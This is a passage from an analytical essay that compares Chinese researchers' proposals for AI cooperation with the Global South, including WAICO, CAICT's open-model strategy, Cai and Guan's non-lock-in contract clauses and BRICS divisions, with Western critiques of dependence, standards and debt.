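Xue was also open about what China gains. Chinese companies would find new markets by installing systems and building infrastructure abroad "according to market principles", and they could bring applications invented there back to China. These benefits give the companies a reason to keep investing after a diplomatic campaign ends, but also to prefer customers who can pay. That preference may help explain why so many of the projects are in the Gulf and the richer parts of Southeast Asia.

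Xue rejected the idea that WAICO, the new Shanghai-based organisation, would replace the UN in some areas. He said that the UN has 193 members and the legitimacy to bring countries together, and that WAICO would help turn agreed ideas into action. This division of work is plausible, but WAICO was still too new to judge by its results.

Xiao Qian, Xue's colleague at Tsinghua, argues that AI governance should address development as well as safety. In the CGTN commentary *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao (2026) writes that uses in health, farming, education and disaster prevention are often more immediate for Southern countries than debates about the most advanced models, and that international cooperation should therefore widen access to AI's benefits as well as manage its risks.

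The argument about priorities is convincing as long as "safety" means the dangers of frontier models. But everyday misuse is already an urgent problem in poorer countries. Zhang and Chen cite a 1,550% rise in deepfake fraud cases in Indonesia between 2023 and 2024, and Yao thinks Southern countries are more exposed to such harms because they have fewer means of detecting them. A government that uses AI in banking or welfare needs to be able to check it from the start.

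Xiao also differs from Fudan's Zhang and Chen on data. Xiao lists rules that keep data inside a country, along with export controls on chips, among the barriers that create new digital divides. Zhang and Chen treat Indonesia's restrictions on data transfers as a legitimate part of sovereign AI. Both have a point, because such rules can protect citizens' records but also raise costs for small countries that can't support their own data centre.

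### What CAICT adds

In its industry survey, CAICT spends only about one sentence on the AI divide, saying that a few countries hold most of the technology and most developing countries struggle to use it. Its remedy, "open-source ecosystem plus local expansion", is close to Zhang and Chen's formula. CAICT proposes open-source centres within BRICS and other groups, joint innovation centres and more work on multilingual models.

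CAICT recommends a division of labour in which developed countries might concentrate on basic algorithms and advanced chip design, while developing countries work on data and applications. This fits poorly with the aim of closing the gap. CAICT calls the arrangement complementary, but it looks very much like the "hierarchical stratification" that Jiang Tianjiao warns against.

CAICT explains in more detail how companies make money from open models. They give away a basic model to attract users, then charge for technical support, custom development and cloud services. This strategy had brought Chinese models more than 10 billion downloads by December 2025. By August 2025, 60% of fine-tuned models were based on Chinese ones, up from 10% in February 2024. But the download count doesn't measure how many users live in poor countries, and one user can download many models.

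CAICT treats technical standards mainly as a field where China is making progress. China has led 47 published AI standards at the International Telecommunication Union and is working on 63 more. CAICT also wants trade partners to recognise one another's product tests, so that a company could certify an AI product once and sell it in many countries. This might give buyers more choice and lower prices, and would also benefit Chinese exporters.

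The World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a report on AI standards that CAICT's Wei Kai co-led, pays more attention to who writes the standards and acknowledges that countries' unequal say in them indirectly widens the digital divide. Southern countries often adopt standards written elsewhere because they lack the money and specialists to write their own. Mutual recognition would make those standards cheaper to follow but would not give poorer countries more say in them.

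### The contrast with Western services

Fang and colleagues contrast open, cheap Chinese models with closed Western ones that charge for access. Zhang and Chen argue that the European Union draws other countries towards its rules and the United States restricts technology, while China lets partners choose their own form of governance.

The contrast over openness is overstated. Developers can also download and adapt Llama, which is made by the American company Meta. Singapore's national AI programme used Llama for its Southeast Asian language model before switching to Qwen, which Yao says suited the region's languages and cultures better. Both models were open, so the programme switched because of quality and fit. Chinese companies have a strong claim to have become the leading suppliers of open models, but they also sell cloud services, and a bank that rents Alibaba's servers has to pay for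 them just as it would with Microsoft's.

Fang and colleagues are similarly quick to dismiss traditional aid, describing it as money and donated hardware that can't correct the underlying imbalance, but they name no particular programme. Other Chinese researchers mention Western efforts that look quite different, such as IBM's laboratory in São Paulo, Microsoft's courses and Google's research centre in Ghana. These are company programmes, not government aid, and presumably serve the companies' interests, much as Xue expects Chinese projects to do. The shared computing time and regional support centres that Fang and colleagues want would also be a form of aid.

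A fairer test would compare what the same user pays and gets under each arrangement. A large hospital with its own engineers might save money by running Qwen or DeepSeek on its own server. A rural clinic that asks a model twenty questions a day might do better with a closed service, because it would not have to buy a server or hire someone to maintain it. Fang and colleagues do not make this comparison, so their case for open models is stronger on control than on cost.

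## Dependence on China, and where the researchers depart from the official line

A ministry that replaces an American subscription with a Chinese model on a Chinese cloud may only have changed which foreign company it depends on. Official policy already advises poorer countries in general terms to rely on themselves, but a few researchers go further and warn about Chinese suppliers.

None of the Chinese texts contradicts government policy outright. Many of their claims repeat it, some add detail that officials have not given, and fewer qualify it.

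| Claim | Who makes it | Relation to the official line |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls and closed alliances hold poorer countries back | Fang and colleagues | Repeats the 2023 objection to "exclusive groups" |
| China lets partners choose their own form of governance | Zhang and Chen | Repeats the official promise of equal rights for all countries |
| Each region should have a shared centre with 10,000 advanced chips | Cai and Guan | Adds a size, where official plans give none |
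| Governments should assess risks to human rights before using AI in policing or welfare | Fang and colleagues | Adds a compulsory procedure |
| Southern countries differ too much to form one bloc | Cai and Guan | Qualifies the usual picture of a South with common demands |
| Chinese technology can also create dependence | Cai and Guan | Qualifies the picture of Chinese cooperation as a way out of dependence |
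| Chinese projects may transfer little lasting ability | Yao | Qualifies official accounts of success |

Yao comes closest to contradicting the official line by classing China's work as North-South cooperation, when the government calls it South-South. But Yao disagrees only with the label and supports the policy. CAICT's proposal that developing countries concentrate on data and applications also fits badly with the goal of independent development, though CAICT doesn't present it as a disagreement. The published texts are not enough to establish what any of these researchers think privately.

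### Four types of country and no "third pole"

Cai and Guan start their argument about dependence from how much Southern countries differ. They sort the countries by their capabilities and by what their governments want from AI governance.

- **Development-first** countries, such as Nigeria, Kenya and most other members of the African Union, have limited capability and want AI mainly for farming, health and schools.
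- **Rule-balancing** countries, mainly in Southeast Asia, have moderate capability. They use non-binding regional guidelines to avoid choosing between American, European and Chinese rules.
- **Sovereignty-shaping** countries, such as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, have enough money or a large enough market to build some systems and promote rules of their own.
- **External-embedding** countries, such as the Pacific and Caribbean island states, take most of their technology and rules from outside.

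The boundaries between the country types are loose. In the Chinese edition of their report, Cai and Guan say they studied about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 Southern economies and had to estimate some capability levels. Uruguay ranks 55th in the index of government AI readiness they use, ahead of South Africa (65th) and Mexico (77th), yet they class Uruguay as external-embedding and the other two as sovereignty-shaping. A country's type therefore depends a lot on how Cai and Guan interpret its ambitions.

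Because of these differences, Cai and Guan doubt that the South will soon become a "third pole", an organised bloc with its own position in AI governance. The gap in ability between India and Fiji is too wide, and governments disagree about whether development, regulation or autonomy matters most. They also depend on different outsiders, so a country that rents American cloud services, one that runs Chinese networks and one that copies European law would each lose something different in a dispute. India and Brazil may speak for the South, but they also pursue their own industrial advantage.

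Cai and Guan instead expect cooperation on single issues, such as cheaper computing, open models and data in local languages. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, is already building shared language datasets. But most of this cooperation still consists of declarations and working groups, with no joint funding or purchasing. Buying together is one of the few ways small countries could bargain with a large supplier and so limit their dependence on it.

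### What they say about Chinese suppliers

Cai and Guan write that the Chinese route is attractive for its affordable infrastructure and open models, but that technological dependence, rules on sending data across borders and pressure from great-power rivalry need "case-by-case evaluation". This mild but explicit caution about China is a single sentence in a passage that otherwise speaks well of the country's diplomacy, and it follows similar cautions about Europe and the United States.

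They use Cambodia as an example, writing in the Chinese edition that Chinese and Japanese companies supply most of the technology in its AI market. They argue that the government can do very little to enforce its own rules when suppliers decide where data goes and which technical standards apply. Yao cites Cambodia's ByteDC, which uses Huawei's technology, as an example of a domestic cloud. Both descriptions can be true, because the records may stay in Cambodia while the government still needs Huawei to keep the system running.

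Dependence of this kind can begin with a project that looks successful. A foreign partner installs the equipment, gives a short course and leaves. The local staff can't repair or update the system, so the government has to keep paying the supplier. Cai and Guan call this "dependency upon completion". In their view, a project has built capacity only if the recipient can run and improve the system alone, which takes maintenance skills, people who can negotiate contracts and a long-term budget. They compare some projects to development loans with conditions attached, though they admit the comparison is inexact.

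The Chinese edition carries the same warnings as the English one, and its model contract clauses also name China, so Cai and Guan were not just reassuring foreign readers. The Fudan centre prepared the report for a forum at the state-backed Shanghai conference, which suggests that criticism this general is acceptable in public.

The researchers' funding proposals are more specific than anything in the official plans. Cai and Guan want the World Bank, regional development banks, UN agencies and "capable Southern countries" to set up a joint fund. It would pay for at least one shared computing centre per region, with at least 10,000 advanced GPUs and cheap time slots for the least developed countries. It would also train three to five certified technical regulators for each of those countries within three years.

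A computing centre would cost far more than the training programme. There are a little over forty least developed countries, so the programme would need to produce only about 120 to 220 people. The Chinese edition puts the cost of building data centres in Nigeria at about $15 million per megawatt. At that price, a centre would cost about $225 million to build if its 10,000 chips and their cooling drew 15 megawatts. Cai and Guan do not estimate the total or say how much China should contribute.

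### Testing the contract clauses

Cai and Guan's most practical idea is a set of "non-lock-in" clauses for contracts with foreign suppliers. They want at least three kinds of clause in any project with China, the United States, Europe or another outside partner:

- **Openness and auditing:** the country's regulators can check the model's weights (its trained parameters), the origin of its training data and the terms on which the service answers queries.
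- **Data:** the contract fixes where data is stored, when it may leave the country and who has authority over it.
- **Technology transfer and maintenance:** the contract covers essential operating knowledge, the supply of parts and the training of local engineers.

In an invented example, a health ministry runs a DeepSeek model on a Chinese company's cloud. The data centre is in the ministry's own country, as the contract requires, and the national regulator may read the contract. But the company's engineers maintain the system from China, and the contract doesn't cover data transfers, training or spare parts.

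| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator can inspect the weights | Met | DeepSeek publishes them |
| Regulator can check the origin of the training data | Fails | DeepSeek has not disclosed the data |
| Regulator can check the terms of service | Met | It may read the contract |
| Contract fixes where records are stored | Met | The data centre is in the country |
| Contract limits transfers abroad | Fails | Engineers in China might see records, and no terms cover this |
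| Local engineers can run the system | Fails | Nobody has to train them |
| Supply of parts is secure | Fails | The supplier has promised none |

The ministry could fix most of the failures by negotiating harder. It could limit what the remote engineers see, make the supplier train local staff and keep a stock of parts. Negotiation wouldn't fix the training data problem, because the cloud company can't disclose what DeepSeek withholds. Read strictly, the auditing clause would rule out most leading models. A closed American model would do worse than DeepSeek, since the regulator couldn't inspect its training data or its weights.

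The three clauses also omit portable data, open interfaces and terms for leaving a supplier. Cai and Guan recommend these, but in a longer list rather than in the required minimum. The ministry in the example could take its model to another cloud, because DeepSeek's licence allows it, but its patient records and software might still work only with the first company's systems. A contract could therefore satisfy all three clauses and still leave the ministry facing an expensive move.

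Cai and Guan observe that weaker countries often have to accept a ready-made package, so the governments that most need these clauses have the least bargaining power to demand them. They suggest that regional organisations buy cloud services and computing jointly.

### Divisions within BRICS

BRICS might seem a natural place to organise such purchases, but researchers at the Fudan centre found its members far apart. Jiang Tianjiao and colleagues (2026), in *全球南方视角下的大金砖人工智能合作*, a report on AI cooperation among the eleven members, list eight "divisions and challenges". Six are mainly differences between the members:

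- their infrastructure, technology and skills
- the role each wants to play in the group
- their laws
- their reliance on Western technology
- the international forums they prefer
- what they mean by digital sovereignty

The other two are pressure from Western governments and weak participation in global rule-making, which are largely problems that the members share.

Members differ widely in capability. Only about 55% of Ethiopians had electricity in 2022, and about a quarter use the internet, compared with nearly everyone in the United Arab Emirates. Members' ambitions also conflict, because Brazil, India, Russia and South Africa each want a leading role. Jiang and colleagues write that India is wary of strong technological powers in both East and West, which presumably includes China.

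BRICS members also differ in their reliance on the West. India, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates depend heavily on American technology and try to limit the risk. Brazil, South Africa and Egypt are seeking a wider choice of partners, while sanctions have pushed Russia and Iran towards domestic systems. A joint cloud or chip-buying scheme would have to suit all of them, which qualifies the official picture of BRICS as a group ready to act together.

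Jiang and colleagues discuss lock-in only as a problem with American companies. Their example is Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in the Emirates, which came after Washington had pressed G42 to remove Huawei equipment. They cite a Microsoft executive's view that switching cloud systems is so costly that G42 would find it hard to return to Huawei. Yet they recommend opening China's standards for medical devices and online government services to BRICS partners. Shared standards can help equipment from different countries work together, but the team does not discuss the risk that, if mostly Chinese companies build to them, switching away from those companies will also become costly.

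Jiang and colleagues' reading of India's AI summit is similarly one-sided. The Indian government presented the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi as the first global AI summit hosted by a country in the Global South. Jiang and colleagues credit the summit with putting development on the agenda and showing that the South has a stronger voice. They also approve of India's turn towards smaller models for practical uses and its publicly funded pool of chips for start-ups and researchers.

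They then describe three contradictions. India wants strategic autonomy but relies on foreign technology. It promises AI for everyone, but its security policies may threaten algorithmic fairness and minority rights. It also lacks leading technology, so its diplomacy may produce little more than talk. The first point is fair, and it applies equally to a WAICO member that relies on Chinese models. The second would apply at least as well to China, whose domestic controls the team doesn't examine.

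### Rights assessments

Fang and colleagues go further on rights than the official initiatives. They want compulsory human rights impact assessments, in which a government works out who an AI system could harm and how to prevent it. These would cover welfare screening, hiring, credit, medical triage and predictive policing (software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them). People affected by a decision would get an explanation, a human review and a way to appeal.

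The proposal applies to every supplier, so it would cover Chinese policing systems sold abroad, though Fang and colleagues do not mention such sales. They also do not say who would carry out the assessments or give anyone the power to stop a project that fails one.

### Foreign criticism and Xue Lan's reply

Foreign critics argue that China gains influence and control over standards through this cooperation. In *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road*, a paper for the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) in Washington, Thibaut (2026) describes how lock-in can build up. Chinese companies increasingly sell networks, data centres, applications and governance frameworks together. A government that has bought one layer has a reason to buy the next from the same supplier, because the parts will work together. Each purchase makes switching suppliers more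 expensive.

Thibaut reports that by 2021 Huawei had built about half of Africa's 3G networks and 70% of its 4G networks. Many countries therefore already have the bottom layer of Chinese technology, the networks themselves. The figures don't measure how many of these countries went on to buy Chinese AI, or how many tried to switch away from Chinese technology and failed. Thibaut wrote the paper to help democracies compete with China, but it describes a mechanism close to Cai and Guan's, which makes that mechanism more credible.

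In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, Basu (2026) argues that Huawei's position in several countries gives Beijing leverage over how those countries use technology and which standards they adopt. He also argues that China uses diplomacy to make state control of AI more acceptable. But he says that Chinese products are often cheaper and easier to install, and that developing countries are unlikely to adopt China's approach wholesale. He wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions. The WAICO signings from July onwards have made that point out of date, although joining an organisation does not mean copying Chinese law.

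*China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, published by the Indian defence research institute IDSA, similarly argues that widespread use of Chinese models creates dependence and gives China more power to set standards. It treats the 5,000 training places that China offered developing countries in July 2026 as part of the same effort. But it also reports that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have drawn on their own traditions and on EU and UN rules even though they use Chinese digital infrastructure, which is some of the best evidence against the strongest version of the argument.

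This is good evidence against the idea that countries using Chinese equipment automatically adopt Chinese-style laws. It is weaker evidence against lock-in, because a country can pass a European-style data law and still find it too expensive to replace a Chinese cloud service.

In an interview for Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, Xue Lan said that China's concern about the divide was genuine. He called the idea that China sees its technical assistance as a chance to impose its values "really a far-fetched fantasy", and added that China would welcome American participation.

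Xue's reply deals with intentions and values but not with dependence, which can arise even if everyone involved means well. A Chinese company that sells a good, cheap system and trains nobody to run it will leave its customer dependent, even if the company has no political plan.

In the same Eco-Business article, Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University comes closer to the critics. He said developing countries' economic and technological links with China would probably deepen as they adopted its models, infrastructure and technical standards. He thinks WAICO could give Chinese companies a "first-mover advantage". He presents this mostly as an opportunity, and adds that Southeast Asian countries could benefit from competition between suppliers. But he also warns that the rivalry could pressure developing countries to choose a side.

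The critics explain convincingly how dependence could form, and they have good evidence that Chinese companies are widely present. Their evidence that Beijing uses that position to control other countries' AI is weaker. Xue offers his judgement of China's motives but cites no contracts or completed projects showing that partners can leave. The most useful evidence would come from governments that had tried to change supplier and recorded what it cost them.

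### What the Chinese texts leave out

Cai and Guan, Fang and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues all pass over three common foreign concerns about Chinese technology.

Basu warns that a Chinese model might censor subjects such as the right to protest wherever it runs, though he gives no test results. Cai and Guan mention that China's own AI rules include obligations about content, but they don't ask whether those rules affect the answers users get in Kenya or Brazil. This matters for their auditing clause because a regulator who can't see the training data has to test the model's answers for political omissions.

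Another is the export of surveillance systems. Thibaut describes "smart city" projects in Southeast Asia that combine Chinese-built networks with AI-enabled security cameras. The Chinese reports come closest to this subject in Fang and colleagues' call for rights assessments.

The last issue is debt. Thibaut lists unsustainable borrowing and unclear terms on collateral among the weaknesses of China's digital projects. Jiang and colleagues recommend more finance through the BRICS development bank and Belt and Road projects but don't discuss whether borrowers could repay it. Cai and Guan's comparison with conditional loans is about dependence on technology, not Chinese lending. The clauses they recommend cover data, auditing and maintenance but not repayment or collateral, so a government could follow their advice in full and still borrow more than it can repay.
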